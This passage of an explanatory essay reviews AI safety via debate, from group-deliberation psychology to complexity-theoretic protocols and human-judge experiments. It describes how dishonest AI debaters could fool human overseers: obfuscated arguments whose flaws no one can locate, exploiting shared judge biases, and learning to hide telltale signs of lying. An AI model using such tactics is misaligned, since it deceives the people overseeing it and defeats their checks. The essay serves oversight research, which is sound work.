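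For example, three people are choosing between two job candidates. Ben has three strengths, and everyone on the committee knows about all of them. Ann has six, but each member knows about a different two. Every member therefore arrives thinking that Ben is ahead by three to two, although Ann is ahead by six to three. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4. One of Ben's strengths comes up if any of the three mentions it, which has a probability of

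$$1-(1-0.4)^3 = 0.78.$$

Only one person can mention each of Ann's strengths, so each has only a 0.4 probability of coming up. On average, the committee will hear roughly 2.4 of Ben's strengths and 2.4 of Ann's. The discussion makes Ann and Ben sound equally good, and everyone came in preferring Ben.

Doctors have the same difficulty. The review of medical studies reports that groups of doctors diagnosed less accurately when researchers split the information among the members than when everyone had all of it. The groups did better when someone prompted them to pool everything they knew before deciding.

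Hidden profiles are a serious problem for the claim that the correct answer spreads in discussion, but a smaller problem for debate. The committee would have accepted the case for Ann if anyone had put it together. A debater arguing for Ann would have a strong reason to list all six strengths, and in a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides know the same facts. Debate might therefore work better than a committee here, provided the judge can tell that the strengths are real.

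### When everyone already agrees

The members of Ben's committee also had nothing to disagree about. Discussion in such a group can make its members' views more extreme. In *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, Mercier and Landemore (2012) attribute this effect, known as group polarisation, to myside bias. Mercier's later review gives the example of company boards setting chief executives' pay, but also cites a 2015 study that questions how general the effect is.

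People are sometimes right to become more extreme after a discussion. Suppose three people start undecided about a claim, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true. Each should be 67% confident. When they share their evidence, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one, and all three should be 89% confident. But if all three had read the same article, they should stay at 67%. Polarisation is an error when people count the same evidence more than once, or hear only the evidence that favours one side. People in the discussion find it hard to tell whether this is happening. A panel of debate judges who lean the same way from the start could have the same trouble.

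Mercier and Landemore think that results from logic puzzles partly carry over to political questions, such as whether to raise the retirement age. They acknowledge that we may never know for certain whether some political decisions were right. They also define deliberation narrowly, excluding people who use their opponents' arguments only to come up with counterarguments, because those people have not really evaluated the arguments. This definition makes it easier to explain why some discussions fail, but harder to predict whether a discussion will help, because one must first know whether the participants will evaluate the arguments.

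### How quickly the benefit falls

The table puts several of these results on a common scale. The last column shows the percentage by which discussion, or reading other people's reasons, reduced the original error.

| Task | Without discussion | After discussion or reading others' reasons | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy and baguette | 41% right | 91% right | 85% |
| Linda puzzle | 12% right | 84% right | 82% |
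| World Cup goals | Off by 96 | Off by 52 | 46% |
| Elevators | Off by 55 | Off by 48 | 13% |
| Lies on video, one experiment | 48.7% right | 53.2% right | 9% |
| Written holiday accounts | 64.6% right | 66.6% right | 6% |
| Clinical cases, first-year students | 7.44 out of 10 | 7.52 out of 10 | 3% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the exact percentages to mean much, and a gain of 3% may not be a real gain. But the drop from over 80% to under 15% is too large for those differences to explain. Claim (3), that the correct answer spreads in discussion, holds when people can demonstrate the answer to each other, but is at best a weak tendency when they can't.

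None of the averages in the table reverses. Groups do worse than individuals when something steers most members towards the same wrong answer, such as a believable conclusion in the syllogisms that Massolo and colleagues used, or the facts that everyone knows in a hidden profile. An AI debater arguing for the wrong answer would look for influences like these.

The source of the benefit also differs across the rows of the table. On the two puzzles, the benefit must come mostly from recognising good arguments, because other people's answers barely helped without them. On the World Cup question, much of it could come from people's answers moving towards the middle. In detecting lies, nobody has separated the effect of good arguments from that of extra observations or a second look. A debate judge has no group to average with, so only the part of the benefit that comes from recognising good arguments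 or learning new facts would carry over to debate.

Breaking a question into parts may move it up the table. A group that has no idea how many elevators a skyscraper has could estimate how many people work there, how many arrive in the busiest half-hour and how many one elevator can carry in that time. Each part is easier to argue about than the total, and debate relies on a similar idea. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a study in which groups told to break estimates down like this made smaller errors than other groups. People working alone did not get the same benefit from the method. The gain for groups was 0.26 standard deviations, which means that a group using the method would beat one without it about 57% of the time.

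## The claim enters AI safety, 2018 to 2021

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they drew on games such as Go and on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, rather than on research on group discussion. They did not cite Mercier or Sperber. Most of the psychology they cited was about belief bias, which gave them a reason to doubt human judges. The argumentative theory entered the discussion in 2021, as support for a method that already depended on people judging well.

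### Judging as the easier task

The 2018 paper assumes that judging a debate is easier than debating. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would train another model to predict people's verdicts and have it judge most of the debates. If judging is easier, this model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from fewer examples. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that if the assumption were false, developers would need a model that judged as well as a person before they could train the debaters, so they would already have had to solve much of the problem debate was meant to solve. He considered this concern important and unresolved.

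"Judging is easier" can be a claim about problems or about the people judging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate debate by saying that "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one", which is true of many problems. But people may still check badly. Many get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, although a single addition would expose the mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a later test with AI models as debaters and judges. Every debater was better at verifying answers than at producing them, but only some improved the judge's decisions. This depended partly on whether the judge responded to a criticism by checking the answer or just took the critic's word for it.

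Irving also told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't expect "magic in decision making". He would expect a very smart person with a better way to answer a question to be able to explain it to him. This comes close to assuming that good answers can be demonstrated to whoever needs them, which is true of only some questions.

### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough judges. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have come up with, checking its steps against each other and against facts they can look up. A strong judge may be biased, as long as they change their mind when a debater points out the bias. A weak judge accepts arguments that fit their bias and dismisses those that expose it, so debaters learn to make arguments that fit the bias. Debate would make strong judges better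 and weak judges worse, and Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold separates the two.

A simplified case shows why there might be a threshold. Suppose one debater argues honestly, the other argues deceptively, and the judge sides with the honest one 55% of the time. Training then pushes both debaters towards honesty, because it wins more often. If the judge sides with the honest debater only 45% of the time, training pushes both towards deception. A difference of ten percentage points between judges could therefore determine whether training produces honest or deceptive debaters. Real judges don't have a single percentage, and Irving and Askell warn that the threshold could vary from question to question, or that there could be a wide range of judges in between.

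A small experiment from 2018, with a computer program as the judge, illustrates both effects. Irving and colleagues trained the program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When they chose the pixels at random, it got 59.4% of the digits right. They then let two debaters who could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. But when the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the program's mistakes on random pixels had followed no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

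If people are weak judges, developers could select better ones, train them or combine them into panels. Panels can make judgments more or less accurate. If 11 judges err independently, their majority is right 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. The judges' errors will not be independent if a debater has learned a trick that works on most people.

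Irving and Askell were more hopeful about selection and training. They drew on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They would have to test judges on questions with known answers, then rely on them for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving and Askell therefore asked whether the ability to judge carries over from one subject to another, and said they would have little confidence in debate if it did not. They noted that expertise often fails to carry over, but thought that skill at evaluating arguments might. Their paper cites 58 works, none of them by Mercier or Sperber.

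### Ngo's argument

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the connection in January 2021. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) says he first thought debate impractical because debates between people are not very good at reaching the truth. A comparison with Go helped change his mind. A strong enough AI debater can foresee how other lines of argument would go, so the judge can treat the loss of one line as the loss of the whole debate. Human debaters are not good enough for such a strict rule. He suggests that AI debate is more like a debate in which each side consults a large team of experts before every argument. An honest debater could still lose through an unlucky mistake, but developers can run the same debate many times.

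The other was the argumentative theory. Ngo was "reasonably compelled" by the claim that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments rather than to learn about the world. This would explain why people are often overconfident in their claims. Yet people can still reason about complex scientific subjects. If reasoning tends towards the truth despite evolving under poor incentives, AI debate might too, even if developers don't get the training incentives quite right. He adds that, for preventing disasters, reasoning only has to be good enough to detect them, which should be easier than finding the truth about every subtle question.

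Ngo's original text uses the theory more modestly than the production-evaluation asymmetry would allow. It claims only that reasoning can survive bad incentives, not that people judge others' arguments well. His main evidence is science, but another part of the post weakens this evidence. He writes that people debated for thousands of years and gained little knowledge outside mathematics until they also began to rely on testing predictions. If so, the success of science is evidence for arguments combined with experiments. In mathematics, the one exception, people can demonstrate their answers to each other. Ngo concludes that AI debaters should be allowed to make predictions that someone can test, which seems right.

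A fuller argument from the theory to debate would add the asymmetry to Ngo's reasoning. It needs at least six premises.

| Premise | Had psychology tested it by 2021? |
|---|---|
| 1. Human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. | Indirectly. Some of its predictions had held up, but other theories make several of the same ones. |
| 2. People judge others' arguments better than their own. | Yes, in two experiments on short logic problems. |
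| 3. People accept a sound argument and reject the best unsound argument for the opposite answer. | Partly. Many people accepted sound arguments on puzzles, where there was little to be said for the wrong answer. |
| 4. They can still do so when the arguers know far more than they do and have trained to win. | Not directly. |
| 5. Whenever an argument is bad, someone can explain to the judge what is wrong with it. | No. This depends on the question as well as the judge. |
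| 6. The opposing debater will find that explanation and use it. | No. This is a claim about AI systems. |

If all six premises hold, the debater with the right answer should usually win. The first matters least, since the others could be true whatever reasoning evolved for. For the fourth, the closest everyday case is probably a jury that hears opposing expert witnesses, which is the comparison Irving and colleagues made when they announced debate.

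*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post from December 2020, states the fifth premise: "if an argument is bad, then there's an explanation of why it's bad". The same has to hold for bad objections to good arguments. Otherwise an AI could talk a person out of almost any option with clever objections, and nobody could tell valid objections from invalid ones. The post suggests that it is hard to imagine what an inexplicably bad argument would be. But an explanation may exist and still be too difficult for a particular judge to follow.

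### Yudkowsky's evolutionary objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Ngo's post that the claim about evolution "seems obviously false". He imagined a series of increasingly sophisticated types of argument, each of which only people with a particular gene can appreciate. The first person with the gene for a new type finds such arguments convincing, but nobody else does. That person will misjudge what persuades others, which is a handicap in an argument, so the gene must bring some other benefit to spread. Searching for arguments of the new type is useful only once most listeners have the gene.

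For example, suppose the members of a tribe judge a hunting ground by their latest trip there, and one of them is born able to see that ten trips are better evidence than one. That person won't win arguments by pointing this out, since nobody else sees why it matters, but will choose better places to hunt. Yudkowsky adds that if arguments served only to persuade, there would be no reason for convincing arguments to help build a spaceship.

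Ngo agreed that what convinces people is not arbitrary. He said he had meant an adversarial process in which arguers try to convince listeners, and listeners try to distinguish more correct arguments from less correct ones. He also updated the post with a quotation from Mercier and Sperber, who write that reason helps people "evaluate the justifications and arguments that others address to us".

Yudkowsky's objection is good against the claim as Ngo first summarised it, but weaker against Sperber's arms race, in which listeners already protected themselves by checking messages before speakers began to offer arguments. Still, a listener can't benefit from a new type of argument that nobody yet produces, so the first benefit may have come from solitary thinking. That would support critics of the theory, such as Jonathan Evans, who think reasoning also serves individual thought.

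This objection is, if anything, encouraging for debate. If being swayed by good arguments had to be useful in itself, the ability probably has some connection with the truth. But Yudkowsky argued in a second comment that an AI searching hard enough for highly rated sentences would "break" the person rating them.

The clarification also shows that Ngo reads the theory as more adversarial than Mercier does. He contrasts it with theories that emphasise the use of reason in collaboration, whereas Mercier thinks people argue constructively only if they share some incentives.

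### Knowing the rules

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected to the comparison with Go. People know exactly how Go is played and scored, so they need an AI's help only to search through possible moves. For a debate about a moral question to work in the same way, people would have to know the rules of good argument and recognise good arguments when they see them. The debaters' search will find any gaps in this ability. Closing those gaps would then be the real work of aligning AI, and debate would be no more than "a fancy search for high-approval actions". Steiner also pointed out that an argument, unlike a Go stone, might make it impossible for the opponent to win, for instance by convincing the judge to distrust whatever the other side says next.

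Rafael Harth suggested training debaters on physics and mathematics, and eventually asking them for a provably secure way to align AI. Steiner replied that what counts as "aligned" is a moral question. Checking a proposed system against an agreed written specification would be more objective, but Steiner could still imagine a debater winning by what people would consider cheating. Ngo preferred to ask debaters about ways of training AI or directions for research.

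Steiner's requirement resembles two of the conditions that Laughlin and Ellis set for a demonstrable answer. Everyone must accept the same system for solving the problem, and those who are wrong must know enough about that system to recognise the right answer. Go meets both conditions, but moral questions often don't meet the first.

In an online discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter imagined a debater, Alice, whose answer to a factual question rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Even if Alice is honest and careful, she will be too confident about some of them, and her opponent, Bob, can choose to attack only the worst cases. To defend herself, she has to show that she reasoned as well as anyone could have in the time. The judge can accept this defence only if they know what good reasoning from weak evidence looks like, and people are unreliable at recognising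 it.

### A discussion group and a debate judge

Steiner's objection is about the kind of question. The judge's situation also differs from that of someone in a discussion group.

| | Discussion group | Judge of an AI debate | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of ability | Members know about as much as each other | The debaters may know far more than the judge | Mostly against the judge, who can miss flaws, though the debaters can also supply facts that the judge needs |
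| Shared incentives | Everyone usually gains from the right answer | One debater wins only if the other loses | Against, unless rivalry exposes lies as well as goodwill would |
| Chance to answer back | Anyone can object or ask a question | None in the basic form | Against |
| Prior opinion at stake | Most members have an answer to defend | The judge may have none | Both ways: the judge has no mistake to defend, but less reason to look hard for flaws |
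| Selection of the arguers | Largely chance | Training keeps whatever wins | In favour if the judge is strong, against if the judge is weak |

Mercier's claim that more debate leads to better results applies to groups whose members take turns arguing and evaluating, but a longer AI debate only gives the judge more to evaluate.

Irving and Askell emphasise the last row. Once developers have chosen a judge, the debaters learn either to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even if more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Experts are poorly suited to playing the dishonest debater, because many of them have only practised trying to tell the truth. Experiments with human debaters are therefore likely to make judges look better than they are. The same problem is more serious in the research on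 groups, where the people with wrong answers were not trying to deceive anyone.

Irving and Askell mention a 2018 experiment by Chen and others as similar to debate. People first labelled data alone, and then pairs who disagreed discussed their answers and could change them. But the debaters were also the judges, so we learn more from it about discussion groups than about debates with a separate judge.

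### Two debates between experts

Irving and Askell tried letting the judge respond to the debaters. In informal debates at OpenAI, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson, and one of them had to lie. The first question was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which roughly means whether computers can solve any more problems quickly if they can use random numbers. The layperson was present but took little part, and picked the liar.

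Irving was the honest debater. He told the Future of Life Institute that the layperson had misunderstood his framing of the question early on and nobody noticed, so his case seemed harder to make than it was. Similarly, in the puzzle about the collector and the stamp, a correct calculation often failed to persuade people unless someone also explained their mistake, which Irving could not do because he didn't know the layperson had made one.

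In the second debate, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. The debaters disagreed about how quickly a quantum computer can find out whether any combination of inputs makes a logic circuit output "true". The liar claimed that Shor's algorithm does this quickly, in about *N*² steps for *N* inputs. The honest debater said that the time probably grows exponentially. Each could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia, but everything else they said could be a lie. The judge asked for definitions, chose which line of argument to follow, and admitted, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head." The judge and several people who later read the transcript all picked the honest debater.

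That is weak evidence that the questions helped, because there was one debate of each kind, the topics were different, and later readers could see what the first judge had doubted. Irving and Askell say the transcript is only an illustration.

The transcript also shows how judges can be right without recognising a correct argument. In quantum mechanics, each possible state of a computer has a number called an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes' sizes must add up to 1. The liar's method moved a small amount from one amplitude to another. The honest debater objected that this keeps the plain sum constant and so must break the rule about squares. The liar correctly answered that this doesn't follow, because some operations, such as swapping two amplitudes, keep both sums constant. The honest debater then calculated one step and found that the squares no longer added up to 1, but had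 mistakenly added the small amount to both amplitudes instead of adding it to one and subtracting it from the other. Nobody in the transcript mentions the mistake.

The conclusion is still correct. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, their squares add up to 1. Moving 0.06 from the second to the first gives 0.66 and 0.74, whose squares add up to 0.98. The slip adds 0.06 to both, giving 0.66 and 0.86, whose squares add up to 1.18. Either way, the liar's method breaks the rule that the squares must add up to 1, but a judge who had checked the calculation closely should have objected to the slip.

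The judges may have relied on other signs. The liar avoided writing down the exact operation when the honest debater asked for it, and the judge remarked that one of the liar's points was weaker than they would expect from someone with a compelling argument. These are good reasons to suspect a person, but an AI debater trained on many such verdicts could learn to avoid both signs.

A dishonest debater can also learn from the judge's questions what the judge doesn't understand. Irving nevertheless thought that experiments should give debaters as much information about the judge as possible and test whether honesty still wins, because a method that is safe only while debaters lack this information may fail with stronger AI. Beth Barnes later led a longer series of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. Irving recalled in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that she found and fixed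 several flaws in the format before finding one that the researchers could not fix.

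## Arguments the judge cannot check, 2018 to 2026

Beth Barnes and her colleagues could not fix the flaw that arises when an argument is too long for either debater to check. This is one of several reasons a judge might not recognise a correct argument, and debate handles some of them much better than others.

| What the judge can do | Example | Psychological evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole argument, but not think of it | Someone who reads why the ball costs 5 cents | Most of it, including the bat-and-ball problem, the selection task and the Linda puzzle |
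| Check any one step, but not all of them | An auditor with ten million receipts | Almost none |
| Check only some steps, for lack of knowledge | A patient whose doctor argues that a shadow on a scan is harmless | A little, such as the study of first-year medical students |
| Follow every step, but without an agreed standard for the conclusion | A voter who hears the case for raising the retirement age | Studies of political and ethical arguments, which could not score the conclusions as right or wrong |

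How hard an argument is to check depends on the judge as well as the argument, as in Laughlin and Ellis's third condition for a demonstrable answer. A radiologist, for example, could check everything the doctor says about the scan.

Nearly all the encouraging experiments involve arguments that people can check from start to finish. The medical students did not clearly benefit from discussion, and in the studies of political arguments, people's own opinions mattered more than the quality of the arguments they read. But developers want to use debate for work that judges can't fully check.

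### Arguing about a single step

Debate helps most when the judge is checking an argument for errors. The opponent points out the faulty step, and the judge rules only on that step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about the number of primes below some limit.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can tell whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and she answers 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. The judge checks that these add up to 173. Bob knows that the upper half has only 75, so he challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again. As long as her figures add up to a wrong total, at least one of the two halves must be wrong. After ten rounds a single number is left, perhaps 1,001, and Alice has to say that it is prime. The judge finds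 that it equals 7 × 143, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 172 and answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

The judge has checked ten sums and one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so about 330 rounds would settle the question for all numbers of up to 100 digits. No computer could test that many numbers one by one.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. They replace the judge with a computer program, *H*, that must finish in a reasonable time. If *H* has to answer a question *q* alone, it can manage only easy ones. If Alice can offer evidence *x*, then *H* merely has to check it. If Bob can answer with an objection *y*, Alice wins when she has some evidence that survives every possible objection:

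$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Each further exchange allows the debate to settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One example is which player would win a game of Go if both played perfectly, provided the rules limit the number of moves.

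The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the "debate query complexity" of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must look at to decide it correctly. In the paper's main method, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a calculation. Bob gives the location of one result that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that result and the two it came from. Bob needs 20 bits to point to one of a million results, so the judge reads 23 in all, and for a trillion results the judge reads 43. For any problem in PSPACE, the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. However, how much the judge reads may have little to do with how hard it is to judge a claim written in ordinary language.

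Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". The debaters in both papers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge is also right about the last small question by definition, because the theorem defines the correct answer as whatever follows from *H*'s verdicts. If *H* wrongly counted 1,001 as a prime, perfect debaters would settle on 173 and the theorem would still be true.

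### A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred

Real judges make mistakes, but they are less likely to make one if the dispute is narrowed to one step. If a judge has a 99% chance of being right about each step, and errors are independent, the chance of checking a 100-step argument without error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who rules only on one disputed step has a 99% chance of being right.

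But the disputed step may not be a typical one, because the dishonest debater chooses which argument to make. Suppose there are 200 independent routes to the wrong answer, and each has a 1% chance of containing a step that the judge misjudges. The chance that at least one of these routes exists is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

A liar who could find that route would win 87% of the time against a judge who is right about 99% of steps. This is a worst case, since the liar has to know where the judge goes wrong. A debater can't predict a slip caused by tiredness, but training could teach it to exploit a mistake that most people make, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

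A forum post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy in which Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about those questions. The main difficulty, which the post raises, is deciding which set of questions the 1% is measured against. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall in the other 1%. A commenter pointed out the opposite danger, that if Bob can choose what to overrule after hearing the topic, he could overrule every answer that bears on it, since those would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions.

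Judges can also rule for the wrong side when the honest debater has made no mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge did this. In 11 of them, the cause was the judge's own logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw. The researchers selected these debates because the judge had failed, so the debates don't show how common such failures are.

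Experiments are needed to find out whether people do better, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, up from 41.3%. They were judging whole debates, so these figures don't measure how reliably people judge a single step.

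### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob also had to know which half was wrong. Experiments with people examined debates in which the judge lacks such knowledge. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways to get correct answers from experts when a non-expert evaluates them. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, and one debater defended a wrong answer.

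Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that their first judges, recruited online, judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges read carefully but didn't know much physics, which is close to the situation debate is meant for.

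The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules in response. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the team made both sides state explicit claims and continue the debate on one of them. When they used a vague word and later gave it whichever meaning suited them, the team introduced cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means questioning a copy saved when the debater made the statement, so its answers can't be adapted to what came later in the debate. With people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

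They found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, which are so large or complex that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate the flaw. The dishonest debater builds one by picking a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports their answer, and then defends each part in the same way.

A version in pure logic shows why this works. Suppose the answer *F* is false, and neither debater knows whether some other claim *A* is true. The liar asserts *A*, and also asserts that if *A* is true then *F* is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which, because that depends on whether *A* is true. The liar can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 of them, still with exactly one false. The honest debater is sure that there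 is a mistake but can say only that each assertion has about a 0.1% chance of being false. The judge would have to check half of them to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

Telling judges to reject long arguments of this kind would not help, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest opponent can always say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about the physics problems. These parts already contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

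The evidence for this is the team's experience with a small set of physics problems. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". A fresh expert might have found some of them. But the logical version doesn't depend on anyone's skill at physics, so the problem is at least possible in principle.

A more discerning judge would not help, because nobody shows the judge the flaw. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, people are good at evaluating the arguments others offer them, but here the honest debater can say only that something must be wrong. The debaters in the PSPACE theorem avoid this problem only because unlimited computing power lets them find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with real debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust to a few mistakes.

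### Estimating where the flaw might be

One response is to have the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could check, roughly as Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written-out argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. The debate proceeds like this:

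1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into a few claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's later estimates, or the person's verdict, show that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she said. The more wrong he was, the more she earns.

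Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument, because she can't find its flaw either.

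However, Bob can also cast doubt on honest arguments by being slightly unsure of everything. To prevent this, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if reversing each claim's correct answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ is better.

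Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most of 99 studies show that it does, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, one mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. This kind of debate therefore works well for arguments that pool a lot of evidence but badly for mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and use this kind of debate for less exact claims.

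If Alice has no stable argument, she will tend to lose even when she is right. This is a reasonable way to fail, because the protocol rejects some true answers instead of accepting false ones. But the protocol's guarantee of correct answers also requires that an AI can answer every claim in the honest argument, that training brings both debaters close to their best strategies, and that the person's final verdict is correct. Even then, the guarantee holds only for most questions. Alice also has to split her argument into very few claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for *q* claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

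The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is lying about the 66 studies, he has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. Honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, which is a stronger guarantee than before.

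The debate must be repeated many times to catch a lie reliably. If each claim rests on 99 others, through five levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie in each debate. About 3,100 debates would catch it with 95% probability, and each ends with a person judging one claim. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better unless it uses information about how people arrive at their answers, as well as the answers themselves.

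These figures again assume that the person judges the last claim correctly. If the person were right only 99% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,100 debates because of the person's errors. A dishonest Alice might lose only about 34, so the two would be very hard to tell apart. Asking several people about each claim would reduce random errors, but not errors that people share.

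### Missing knowledge and missing standards

Under these conditions, the theorems apply to the auditor, who can check any one step though not all of them, but not to the patient, who doesn't know enough to check some steps.

Debate can still help the patient a little. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that there is only one forgetful functor and only one left adjoint. Alice denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong, just as anyone can see that if there is one king and everybody has one mother, there is only one king's mother.

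This works because the debaters agree on the premises. If they disagree about one, they have to replace it with something the judge does know, which may take a long argument. If both are copies of a model with the same misconception, they may agree on a false premise and the judge will never hear it questioned. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not explain to a layperson in a reasonable time. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. The judge then has to rely on their own knowledge or decide whom to trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that earlier successes in supervising AI were probably due in part to people knowing things the models did not. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

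The theorems help even less with questions that have no agreed standard, such as the right retirement age. They all assume that the person's final answer is correct, but two careful people may answer these questions differently. Each could learn from a debate what they would think after hearing the best objections. That might be valuable, but it would not show that either was right.

Some AI safety research may also rest on arguments that human judges cannot check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call many of the field's tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. They expect the mistakes that remain in AI-written research to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the others. They also doubt that existing forms of debate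 can handle such tasks, because nobody has a good way to combine evidence when one piece depends on another. For example, ten experiments that share a hidden fault may look like ten separate reasons to believe a system is safe.

Irving and colleagues would like debaters to be able to admit ignorance, writing that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." For example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and win unless Bob names an advantage of one place that nothing about the other offsets. But a debater could also claim ignorance about a question that does have an answer, and the judge would have to notice.

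## Experiments with judges of debates, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about debate assume that whoever settles the last disputed point gets it right. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often people do this by having them judge debates about questions with known answers. These experiments are the most direct tests of claim (4), that people can still recognise a correct argument when the arguers know far more and have trained to win. The debaters always knew something the judge didn't, but no human judge faced AI debaters trained on a long series of human verdicts, so the experiments test the effect of the knowledge gap better than the effect of training.

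Judges were more accurate when they could check something themselves. They were right in 78% to 88% of debates when they saw genuine quotations from a text they hadn't read, compared with 58% to 70% when they had to rely on the debaters' claims about the facts.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, and a judge who already knows the subject will do better without any help. Researchers therefore compare the accuracy of judges who see a debate with that of judges working alone, judges in consultancy, or both.

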